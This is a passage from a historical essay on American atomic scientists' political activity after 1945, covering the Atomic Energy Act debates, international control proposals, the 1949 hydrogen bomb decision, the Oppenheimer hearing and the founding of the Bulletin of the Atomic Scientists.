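A fair objection to the scientists' campaign is that May-Johnson also allowed civilian control. The president would have appointed the administrator and deputy with the Senate's consent, and could have chosen civilians for both. Drueding, who is sympathetic to the movement, accepts that the bill was not an overt attempt to seize power for the military. But the scientists had some reason for suspicion. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopaedia article, records that the War Department's original draft gave four of the nine seats on the commission to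 military members. The revised bill removed the reserved seats but still allowed officers to hold the two most important posts, administrator and deputy.

### Why Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence accepted May-Johnson

On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for publication endorsing the bill. They argued that the laboratories needed a law quickly to keep work from stalling, and that experienced people had drafted this one. Oppenheimer told Congress that "you could do almost anything under that bill", and that a wise commission could operate almost freely. He meant this as praise, but his critics objected that an unwise commission would have the same freedom.

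The three men had worked closely with officials for years and trusted them, while junior scientists had mostly met the military as the people who enforced security rules. Opposition was fiercest at Chicago and Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had kept the wartime secrecy rules looser, many were willing to believe him when he said he was improving the bill and that public protest would do harm.

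The three lost much of that trust because of the telegram. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago when the bill arrived, wrote home that "these worthy men were duped" and had never had a chance to see the bill. According to an unconfirmed rumour, Groves had briefed them orally and left out the possibility of military control. Their support for the bill was not firm either. Time called Oppenheimer's "halfhearted" and reported his view that total control should not be the pattern for the future. Arthur Compton, the fourth member of the Scientific Panel, refused to sign the telegram and testified against the bill's security provisions. But he was not an ally of the movement, and he complained to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by airing their views with congressmen.

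### How Truman's support fell away

May had meant to move the bill quickly. His committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, with Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant among the witnesses, and then closed them. After the scientists protested, he allowed a second day, on 18 October, when Szilárd and Anderson testified. Letters against the bill reached Congress from across the country, and May's committee began to narrow the commission's powers and soften the penalties.

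Other people were obstructing the bill for their own reasons. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold it up while he tried to get a joint congressional committee to deal with atomic energy. Inside the administration, John Snyder, who ran the office for converting the economy to peacetime, gave Truman a list of the bill's faults, including that it did little to encourage research on peaceful uses. Truman withdrew his support in November.

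McMahon, who saw a chance to make his name, became chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy. Condon advised the committee, and scientists taught its members physics. On 1 February 1946, Truman wrote to McMahon asking for a full-time commission "composed exclusively of civilians" and real freedom to do independent research (Truman Library, 1946). In four months, the president had moved from the Army's position to one very close to the scientists'.

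### What the final Act kept and lost

On 16 February news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring that had passed on information about the bomb. Wellerstein (2013) holds in *Liminal 1946* that Groves leaked the story to the press. Groves was not very worried about the spies, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the story was useful against people who wanted less secrecy. Letters to Congress in support of McMahon's bill dwindled almost overnight.

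In March Vandenberg proposed a military board that the commission would have to consult on anything the board thought related to defence. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington to try to change the proposal. He won over General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, and with his support persuaded Vandenberg to limit the board to military applications. Some of the scientists' groups thought Hogness could have got more, but none actively opposed the new wording.

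The scientists had less success with secrecy. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* quotes a section of the first McMahon bill that began with the free dissemination of basic scientific information. The Senate committee dropped that language and changed the section's title from "Dissemination" to "Control". The House then passed the bill with 71 amendments. A conference of the two chambers rejected a plan to put military officers on the commission, but kept the death penalty and a large role for the FBI. Truman signed the law on 1 August.

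The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it for power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. The definition applied no matter who produced the data, so it could cover a university physicist's own calculations. Disclosing restricted data was a crime if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that this would happen. Before anyone could see restricted data, the FBI had to report on their "character, associations, and loyalty". The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Its secrecy rules were in some ways harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated.

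The scientists got their civilian commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbade commissioners to hold any other job, which kept serving officers off the commission. Among its senior staff, the Act made an exception only for the head of the weapons division. The Military Liaison Committee could not overrule the commission. It could take a complaint to the secretary of war or of the navy, who could take it to the president. But the committee decided for itself which matters were military, and the president could authorise the armed forces to make their own weapons.

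Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in the Harvard Crimson article *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. He complained that the commission had to share its information with the military while the military could keep its own files closed. He was wrong, at least about the final text, which required each side to keep the other fully informed.

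Neither bill dealt with when the United States might use atomic weapons, the question that had troubled the Chicago scientists in 1945. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act contained nothing on the subject. The Act dealt with who made the weapons and who held them. Under Truman the commission kept almost the whole stockpile, but from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military took custody of nearly every weapon, without Congress having to change the relevant clause much. The scientists had influenced the rules for running the programme but had gained no control over the decision to use the weapons.

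### How much of this was the scientists' doing

The scientists' clearest effect was to delay May's bill. He had planned one day of hearings, with only witnesses who favoured the bill, and the War Department had the president's backing. Without an organised protest in the second week of October, the House would quite likely have passed the bill that month. Vandenberg might still have held it up in the Senate, but his dispute was over which committee should handle it. The scientists gave senators a reason to dislike the bill itself, and then helped to write the alternative.

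The scientists could not have won civilian control without an ambitious senator, a president without strong views on the matter, and a public tired of the Army's wartime powers. Civilian control was also an old American principle, and Truman's letter to McMahon cited statutes going back to 1870. That probably explains why it survived the spy scare when openness did not. The Federation lobbied for both with the same people and methods, but after February it won only where it was defending something many Americans already believed. Even then, individual scientists could influence the details, as Hogness did with Eisenhower.

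It is harder to know whether a May-Johnson commission would have behaved very differently. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, accused the civilian commission of being afraid to displease conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, quotes his letter to its chairman. Truman could have appointed equally cautious civilians under the May-Johnson bill, but whether there was a full-time civilian commission at all would also have depended on whom he chose.

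### The plan for international control

Most of the scientists in the movement saw the domestic law as a preliminary to an international agreement. They had opposed the May-Johnson bill partly because they thought it would frighten other countries away from negotiations. By November 1945 they were studying how inspectors might detect secret weapons work, and in January 1946 a War Department committee that included several of them took over the studies.

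The same month, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee appointed a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Oppenheimer, the board's chief scientist, began by giving the other members a two-day course in nuclear physics. The board finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

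The consultants did not think inspection would work by itself. If a treaty merely banned bombs, each country would still run its own mines and reactors, and many inspectors would be needed to work out what every plant was for. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers on detective work, and governments would resent the inspections. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would control the world's uranium and carry out the dangerous activities itself. Cheating would be easier to spot because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. Countries could still use atomic energy for peaceful purposes, but nobody would be allowed to make weapons.

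Truman and James Byrnes, now secretary of state, did not much like the plan. But someone leaked it, the State Department published it, and people took it to be the American position. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, and in June Baruch put forward a version with important changes. He wanted the treaty to set the punishment for violations in advance and to stop any country from using its Security Council veto to escape it. He said explicitly that inspectors must have full access to the Soviet Union. The United States would keep its few bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not trying to build one.

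Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan that also banned making and using atomic weapons. It required the United States to disarm before anything else took effect, and left each state to police itself. The Americans would have had to give up their bombs in return for Stalin's promise, whereas Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory while only the Americans had bombs. In July, with the talks under way, the United States set off two atomic test explosions at Bikini Atoll, using its Navy's ships as targets, while the world's press watched. In September Baruch told Truman that he saw no prospect of agreement. By the spring of 1948 the talks were formally deadlocked.

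Oppenheimer and others blamed Baruch for wrecking the plan. Wellerstein thinks several of Baruch's changes look astute in hindsight, because disputes about inspection and violations have troubled arms control ever since. The original report would probably have failed too, because Stalin was already trying to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day 1946. Any effective version also required the Soviet Union to become much more open, and the American military expected to rely on atomic weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. Wellerstein can imagine a less dangerous Cold War, but regards some of the hopes of 1946 as fantasy.

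### Why a statute was easier than a treaty

Atomic scientists influenced the American plan. Oppenheimer helped to write it, and ideas that Niels Bohr had failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to accept became the declared policy of the United States for a few months. But a treaty needed Stalin's consent, and the Federation had no way to obtain it. Its methods, such as testifying and getting voters to write letters, could not be used in the Soviet Union, where physicists had no freedom to form a lobby of their own.

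The scientists had also started with an easier job in Washington. To stop the May-Johnson bill, they only had to raise enough doubts to make Congress hesitate, and the existing arrangements continued in the meantime. Delay did not help them with international control, because the United States and the Soviet Union could both go on working on bombs while their diplomats talked.

Their slogan also had a weakness, because a senator frightened by a weapon with no defence could decide that the United States should keep it to itself. Time's *The Congress* reports that, after five months of argument, the members of McMahon's committee agreed on one point, that the country should keep the secret. The scientists had been telling them all along that there was no secret. They were largely right about the physics, but senators also had to judge whether to trust the Soviet Union, which was not a question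 of physics.

### The movement's decline

The deadlock at the United Nations took away the movement's main purpose, and suspicion of communists weakened the movement further. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee for Atomic Information, which the scientists had set up to educate the public, fired its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that politics was the reason, but Drueding cites FBI documents indicating that it wanted to remove any possible communist influence. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or in other left-wing causes had growing trouble getting security clearances, partly because the law they had lobbied for required the FBI to investigate their associations. Condon, by then head of the National Bureau of Standards, spent years under suspicion from the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which never proved anything against him.

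The scientists grew more careful. Internal memos told members to keep political opinions separate from scientific facts, roughly what Compton had demanded of them in 1945. By 1950, lack of money and political pressure had nearly ended the movement, although the Federation survived.

Many of the movement's members had meanwhile gone back to government work. While Congress was still arguing over the atomic bill, Time reported that the Army and Navy were signing research contracts with universities. Groves later joked that after about six months of freedom the rebels' feet began to itch, and that almost all of them came back because the work was too exciting. According to an account published by the Los Alamos Study Group, this is too simple, because most of them could have refused government money only by changing their profession.

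## The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

As the atomic scientists' movement faded, several scientists who had advised the government during the war still had influence with it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine outside experts whom the president appointed to advise on scientific and technical matters. In October 1949 the GAC opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then usually called the Super. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

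### Advice the commission usually followed

The members elected Oppenheimer chairman. Conant, Fermi, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate in physics, also belonged. By 1949 the others were Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech; the metallurgist Cyril Smith; and two men from industry, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley. Several of them also sat on other government committees. The physicist York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, thinks this gave them more influence than a list of their posts would suggest.

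The committee's members also saw secret data that many senior officials did not. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, had to advise on the Super without knowing how many atomic bombs the country had. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described this in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He added that the five commissioners had formal authority but almost always followed the GAC on technical questions.

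In June 1948 Oppenheimer proposed that Los Alamos speed up work on the booster, a fission bomb with a little deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at its core. The fission explosion makes them fuse, and the neutrons this releases split more of the uranium or plutonium. Conant disliked the proposal because the booster was a step towards the Super, but the committee recommended the work, along with more tritium production. The AEC put the booster into its plans for 1949, and Los Alamos tested one in the spring of 1951.

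The committee had also helped keep work on the Super slow. In February 1947 Fermi persuaded it to support research, but a month later Oppenheimer proposed giving that research a low priority. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the fullest history of the dispute, cites Teller's recollection that only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of eleven months.

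### The push for the Super

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from it over the North Pacific. The GAC met in September and put off new recommendations. Oppenheimer reported that the members were less concerned about the Soviet bomb than about how the American public and government would react to it.

On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC commissioners, asked his colleagues for "a quantum jump", an effort on the scale of the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, went to Los Alamos to talk to Teller and then to Washington to see Senator McMahon, who now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They told him that the Soviet Union might already be ahead and that, for the first time, they were afraid America would lose a war. Truman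 may have known almost nothing about the Super until then, so the scientists who wanted it also had some influence, at least over what the president had to decide.

Few of the scientists had held the same view throughout. In June 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton had endorsed using the atomic bomb on Japan. In September the same four men advised against developing the Super, and Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster the weapon would cause. By 1949 Compton and Lawrence wanted the Super, and Oppenheimer was undecided. He wrote to Conant on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", though he thought it dangerous to treat it as the way to save the country. Conant had already told him it would be built "over my dead body".

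### The weekend of 29 and 30 October

The AEC asked the GAC whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether the weapon would be worth two existing bombs, or five, or fifty. The members began hearing witnesses on Friday 28 October, before the formal meeting. Kennan talked about the Soviet Union, and Hans Bethe about the technical obstacles. Robert Serber, a Berkeley theorist, supported Lawrence's plan for a reactor that could make tritium but did not endorse the Super.

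On Saturday the commissioners and military leaders joined the committee. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Super's main value would be psychological. No one from the military seems to have had a list of targets that needed so large a bomb.

Lilienthal, who chaired the AEC, wrote down what the members said that afternoon. Conant was flatly against the weapon on moral grounds, and Rowe agreed, saying, "We built one Frankenstein." Buckley could not see why a bigger bomb raised a different moral question, and Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Fermi thought they should find out whether it would work and decide later whether to use it. Rabi expected the government to go ahead whatever they said. By Sunday, all eight members present opposed an all-out programme. Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect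 of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

### What the committee advised

Before turning to the hydrogen bomb in its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material, more work on battlefield atomic weapons, a new source of neutrons and continued work on the booster. York emphasises these requests because people later accused the members of opposing nuclear weapons in general. Production did then increase greatly, so the government accepted much of the report.

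The technical argument about the Super concerned a particular design that Teller had worked on since 1942, in which a fission bomb would heat a cylinder of liquid deuterium until the nuclei began to fuse. A fission bomb was not hot enough to start the reaction in pure deuterium, so the designers meant to add tritium, which fuses at a lower temperature. Reactors had to make the tritium with neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, estimated that making one kilogram of tritium meant making about 70 kilograms less plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

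The committee warned that only building and exploding the weapon could show whether the design would work, and that many tests might be necessary. It still gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of success within five years. This estimate is strong evidence against the later charge that Oppenheimer had exaggerated the difficulties to disguise a moral objection.

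Its strategic argument was that a Super would add little to what the United States could already do. An explosion's energy spreads through a volume, so the radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, and the area with the square of that radius. A bomb a thousand times as powerful therefore destroys about a hundred times the area. In a letter that December, DuBridge wrote that he thought thirty atomic bombs could do the same job as one Super against any realistic target. The Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced four more. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that it would destroy only two or three times as much area as atomic bombs for the same resources.

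The six members who signed the majority annex (Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, Smith and Buckley) added that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, reprisals with America's stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective." They expected owning such a weapon to turn world opinion against the United States. Conant also worried that the Super would seem an easy answer to the Soviet bomb and distract the country from building up its conventional forces in Europe.

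The committee's moral argument was that a bomb able to devastate hundreds of square miles could not be confined to a military target, so deciding to use it meant deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. The majority wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi, in a separate annex, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

The two groups differed over what the United States should promise. The majority wanted it to renounce the Super unconditionally, as an example to the world. Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to say that starting to develop the weapon was wrong, and invite other countries to pledge not to build it either. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others would probably detect the test.

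These arguments were weaker as policy than as protest. The majority did not explain why a country that already had a large stock of atomic bombs, and had just asked for more, should find the hydrogen bomb intolerable under any circumstances. Buckley had raised that objection on Saturday and signed anyway. DuBridge answered that if America's moral position was already bad, there was no reason to make it worse. Galison and Bernstein also point out that the members never said why they had supported slow research on the Super since 1947 but opposed it once others wanted to speed it up.

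### How Truman decided

The AEC normally decided on new weapons itself, after consulting the military. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told Truman on the commission's behalf that the hydrogen bomb was too important to be decided that way. The GAC's opposition probably contributed to this judgment. If the advisers had approved of the bomb, the commissioners might have treated it like any other new weapon.

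The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the commission's only physicist, advised against developing the Super at that time. Smyth argued that Truman could reverse a negative decision more easily than a positive one. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the Super if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean thought that publicly renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

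In the following weeks Truman heard mostly from supporters of the hydrogen bomb. McMahon wrote that he saw no moral difference between one explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. Strauss wrote that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs advised on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. In January they denied that they intended to destroy large cities as an end in itself, and argued that since war itself was immoral, it was folly to call one weapon more immoral than another. They put the cost of finding out whether a Super would work at $100 million to $200 million.

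Truman had asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Dean Acheson, now secretary of state, to advise him. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal did not, so Acheson's view mattered most. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and came away baffled, asking an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The majority annex did not depend on Soviet restraint, since it held that atomic bombs would be enough even if the Russians built a Super. But Acheson's question was a fair one to ask of Oppenheimer, who evidently hoped for such restraint. Oppenheimer had told Alvarez over lunch on 29 October that the Soviet Union would build the weapon if America did, but not otherwise, and neither he nor Conant ever gave good reasons for thinking so.

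By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' case made sense to him, and later that month Smyth and Pike were wavering. Acheson's group met only twice. On 31 January 1950, straight after the second meeting, they saw Truman for seven minutes and recommended finding out whether the Super could be built. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to say explicitly that a decision on production would come later, but gave this up when Johnson objected. Lilienthal went along reluctantly, and Truman cut short his attempt to explain why. According to Acheson's assistant, the president asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said, "we have no choice."

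The public announcement that day said only that the AEC would "continue" its work on all forms of atomic weapons. In a secret order on 10 March, Truman had the AEC prepare to produce hydrogen bombs without waiting to learn whether they would work. The day after his January decision, he had learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime British team at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had attended a conference on the Super in 1946. Because of its timing, the news could have influenced only the March order.

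Galison and Bernstein call the January decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations, his worry about Congress and his trust in Acheson. They seem right that he would not have renounced the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. It is less clear that he would have refused to seek an agreement first, because nobody gave him a worked-out proposal for one.

### Debating in secret

The GAC had wanted Truman to tell the public what a Super was and why the country would not build it, but Truman wanted to decide before any public debate began. A senator mentioned the weapon on television on 1 November, but almost nobody noticed until the *Washington Post* ran a story on 18 November. Truman then barred government employees and scientific advisers from speaking publicly about it, and the GAC's members seem to have obeyed.

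The rule applied to both sides but hurt the opponents more. Supporters of the Super had allies with clearances in the Pentagon, and McMahon's committee could threaten the president with trouble in Congress. The opponents' natural allies were outside the government. Conant had expected churches to support a firm stand, but nobody could ask them. Many physicists who later objected in public did not know that there was a decision to influence. The GAC's members had also gone home after their October meeting. Rabi later regretted this, and complained that the weapon's supporters had broken the rules by lobbying. (Galison and Bernstein reply, reasonably, that Oppenheimer was lobbying too.)

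Some of the secrecy was the scientists' own choice. The editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had declined to publish speculation about a hydrogen bomb in case it encouraged the Soviet Union to start work on one. Bethe feared that a public argument would have the same effect. Szilárd opposed the weapon but thought the public would make the wrong decision about it until the government had made the Soviet Union a generous peace offer.

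An open debate would probably not have got the GAC majority what it wanted, but it might have helped Fermi and Rabi. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour of building the bomb and 18 per cent against. About half of respondents wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and in March 68 per cent did, though most expected the attempt to fail.

When Lilienthal told the GAC about the decision, he found the meeting "like a funeral party", especially when he said that they still could not talk about it. Some members asked whether they should resign, and he persuaded them to stay. Three days after the announcement, Bethe and eleven other physicists, who were free to speak, called for the United States to pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first, but no one ever proposed this to Truman.

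### A new design

The programme Truman had ordered soon ran into trouble. At Los Alamos, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that Teller had greatly underestimated how much tritium was needed to start the reaction. Ulam and Fermi, who had gone back to work on the weapon after Truman's decision, then found that the reaction would probably die out even if it started, because the deuterium would lose heat faster than fusion supplied it. In November 1950 Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones.

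Bethe concluded in a secret 1952 history of the programme that every important point of the 1946 plan had been wrong. He thought the GAC's technical doubts had proved far more justified than the committee itself had imagined. Hirsch and Mathews report that he also thought the calculations could have been done earlier, since the data already existed. If the AEC had insisted on them in 1949, the bomb's opponents would have had a much better argument than cost per square mile.

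In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way around the problem. Ulam's idea was to use a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned. Teller proposed compressing it with the bomb's radiation rather than its shock wave. Dense fuel loses energy more slowly, so the reaction can sustain itself without large amounts of tritium. They described the idea in a report of 9 March, and in June the GAC and the AEC met at Princeton to discuss it. Teller recalled that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the new approach.

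Oppenheimer later said of such a design that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The remark is odd because he had signed a statement that the weapon should never exist. Most of the opposition had already weakened before the new design. The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 persuaded Bethe, among others, to consult for Los Alamos, though he still hoped the bomb would prove impossible. Bethe had always said he would help if the Russians might get the weapon first, and once the new design showed him that it was feasible, he assumed there was a race.

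The change of mind was consistent with the technical and strategic arguments of 1949, which had relied on the design being costly, needing too much tritium and possibly failing. It is harder to reconcile with the moral argument. The majority had written that the danger to mankind "wholly outweigh[ed]" any military advantage, and a Super with a workable design would kill just as many people.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

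In April 1952 Acheson's State Department set up a panel on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, the college president John Dickey, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. Bundy was the panel's secretary.

The panel proposed not holding the first full test of the new design, which was due that autumn. Bush's reasoning was close to what Fermi and Rabi had written in 1949. Nobody could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and other countries would know about a test at once, so an agreement not to test would need no separate policing. But the agreement was only worth making before the first explosion, because afterwards one side would already have the weapon. Bush and Oppenheimer also feared that Soviet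 scientists would learn how the bomb worked from its fallout. Bush had chaired the group that reviewed debris from the 1949 Soviet test, and knew that the debris had revealed the type of bomb.

Bush took the case for delay to Acheson, who would not try to stop a test that had so much technical and political support. Nobody asked Truman to delay it to try for an agreement. He wanted to postpone it until after the presidential election to keep the bomb out of the campaign, but gave up when the AEC's advisers said that even a short delay would be too wasteful. On 1 November 1952, three days before the vote, the device exploded in the Pacific with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. Bush said in 1954 that those who had pushed the test through without trying for an agreement had "a great deal to answer for".

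### The case against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer's advice about the Super had meanwhile become a reason to remove him. In 1952 Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilárd to see Byrnes in 1945, urged Truman not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the GAC. So did Farrington Daniels, who had run the Chicago poll, and two Berkeley chemists, Kenneth Pitzer and Wendell Latimer. Pitzer wrote that Oppenheimer had "dragged the brakes". Teller told the FBI much the same, though he said he did not think Oppenheimer disloyal. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer.

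The complaint that Oppenheimer slowed work on the hydrogen bomb had some truth to it. Los Alamos had trouble recruiting theorists in 1950, and its director, Norris Bradbury, thought Oppenheimer's neutrality made this worse. But staying neutral was not sabotage, and the main obstacle was that nobody yet had a design that worked.

Strauss became chairman of the AEC in July 1953. In August the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion, and soon afterward Strauss requested Oppenheimer's security file. In November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, wrote that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent, citing his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as part of the evidence. The government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and a board under Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the Army, heard the case in the spring of 1954.

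All eight hostile witnesses had supported the Super in 1949. Several other supporters of the bomb, including Bradbury, Dean and John von Neumann, testified for Oppenheimer. Teller claimed that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945 the country could have had the weapon about four years earlier. He said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". Gray accepted that opposing the bomb was not in itself an offence. But he insisted that anyone giving such advice must genuinely believe that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities", a test that, as Bundy remarks, President Eisenhower would have failed.

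At the end of June 1954 the AEC ruled that Oppenheimer was a security risk, with only Smyth voting in his favour. Other advisers learned from the case that the government could ask for their opinion, reject it, and years later use it to take away their clearance. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the ruling on the ground that the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

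### Whether restraint would have been safe

Strauss believed that the GAC's advice would have left the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union. York checked this by comparing the two countries' tests. He had been the first director of Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, which Teller had lobbied for, so he had no obvious motive to side with the hydrogen bomb's opponents. He imagined that the United States had followed all of the GAC's advice, including its advice on better fission bombs, and that the Soviet Union had ignored the example and continued its hydrogen bomb work.

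| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | By November 1952 | By November 1952 |
| Soviet bomb with some fusion, a few hundred kilotons | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
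| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In both of York's alternatives, the Soviet test of August 1953 sets off an American crash programme with better computers and data from the booster test. At worst, the two countries get the superbomb within a few months of each other. York thinks this would have mattered little, because building a useful number of weapons after a first test takes years, and the United States had many more fission bombs in the meantime. He considers a longer Soviet delay more likely, because Soviet scientists would not have had the American test of 1952 to show them that a much better design existed. Fallout from that test may also have given them clues. Bethe agreed about the fallout but said he could not prove it.

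York may be too confident in his dates for the American superbomb. Bethe thought the Teller-Ulam design came from "a series of accidents", including the choice of a particular device for a test in 1951. York describes that test as a response to the Soviet bomb, so under a policy of restraint it might not have happened, and American scientists could have taken longer than three years. But if the idea was so hard to find, Soviet scientists might have taken longer too. York's conclusion about safety also depends more on the stock of fission bombs than on who found the design first. His case is weaker politically. Bundy accepts the technical argument, but thinks no president could have renounced the Super and survived the political damage if the Soviet Union then seemed to make a breakthrough.

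Bundy himself thinks that Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, but that somebody should have given him a third. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear device, while both remained free to do theoretical work. Neither would have had to admit inspectors, which the Soviet Union had always refused to do. The idea was already in the Fermi-Rabi annex, but nobody asked Fermi and Rabi to develop it, and they did not press it. Bundy wrote this thirty years after serving on the panel that proposed much the same thing, so he was partly defending an old position. He also does not discuss a drawback of his ban, that it might well have covered the booster, which Fermi, Rabi and the rest of the GAC strongly favoured.

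The greatest difficulty with the case for American restraint is Stalin. Bundy knew of no evidence that he had hesitated, and York dates the start of high-priority programmes in both countries to about the same time, late 1949 or early 1950. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and exploited it. Sakharov was not present when Stalin decided, but he worked inside the programme from 1948 and had good reason to wish that restraint could have worked.

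His testimony makes it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have followed an American example, as Oppenheimer hoped. It counts less against a test ban, because under a ban Stalin could have kept his laboratories at work and given up only a test that they were not yet ready to conduct. Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the first Soviet test that involved fusion. If the United States had still not tested a superbomb by then, Eisenhower and the new Soviet leaders would still have had a test ban to negotiate. York thought Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors, but he still put the chance of success at much less than even.

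## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Doomsday Clock

While the hydrogen bomb's opponents argued in secret, other veterans of the Manhattan Project could argue publicly in a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The *Bulletin* outlived most of the movement that produced it. Its Doomsday Clock, a clock face with the hands close to midnight, is probably the best-known warning any group of weapons scientists has issued. It is much harder to determine whether the warning has changed anything.

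### A forum for insiders

After Hiroshima, about 200 of the Met Lab's scientists, some 90 per cent of the total, reorganised themselves as the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, according to the American Institute of Physics. On 10 December 1945 the group published a six-page newsletter. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report, edited it with Hyman Goldsmith. According to the University at Albany's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1945-1973*, they wanted to alert the public to "the perils of atomic energy" and the need for civilian control. Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Kennette Benedict's Interview* that Robert Hutchins, the University of Chicago's president, gave $1,000 of his own money and $9,000 of the university's to fund the new publication and a conference on the bomb.

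The newsletter began as an aid to lobbying Congress but soon became a place for argument. *American scientists as public citizens* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2015) traces its debates from atomic espionage to missile defence. Contributors disagreed with one another, and some changed their positions. In the Bulletin's early years Edward Teller called for international control and a world government, but after the Soviet test of 1949 he wanted an arms race.

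Benedict calls the Bulletin the movement's "idea place", and it could exert influence only through publicity. The Federation of American Scientists wrote policy papers for politicians. From 1962 Szilárd's Council for a Livable World helped to elect sympathetic senators, because the Senate has to approve treaties.

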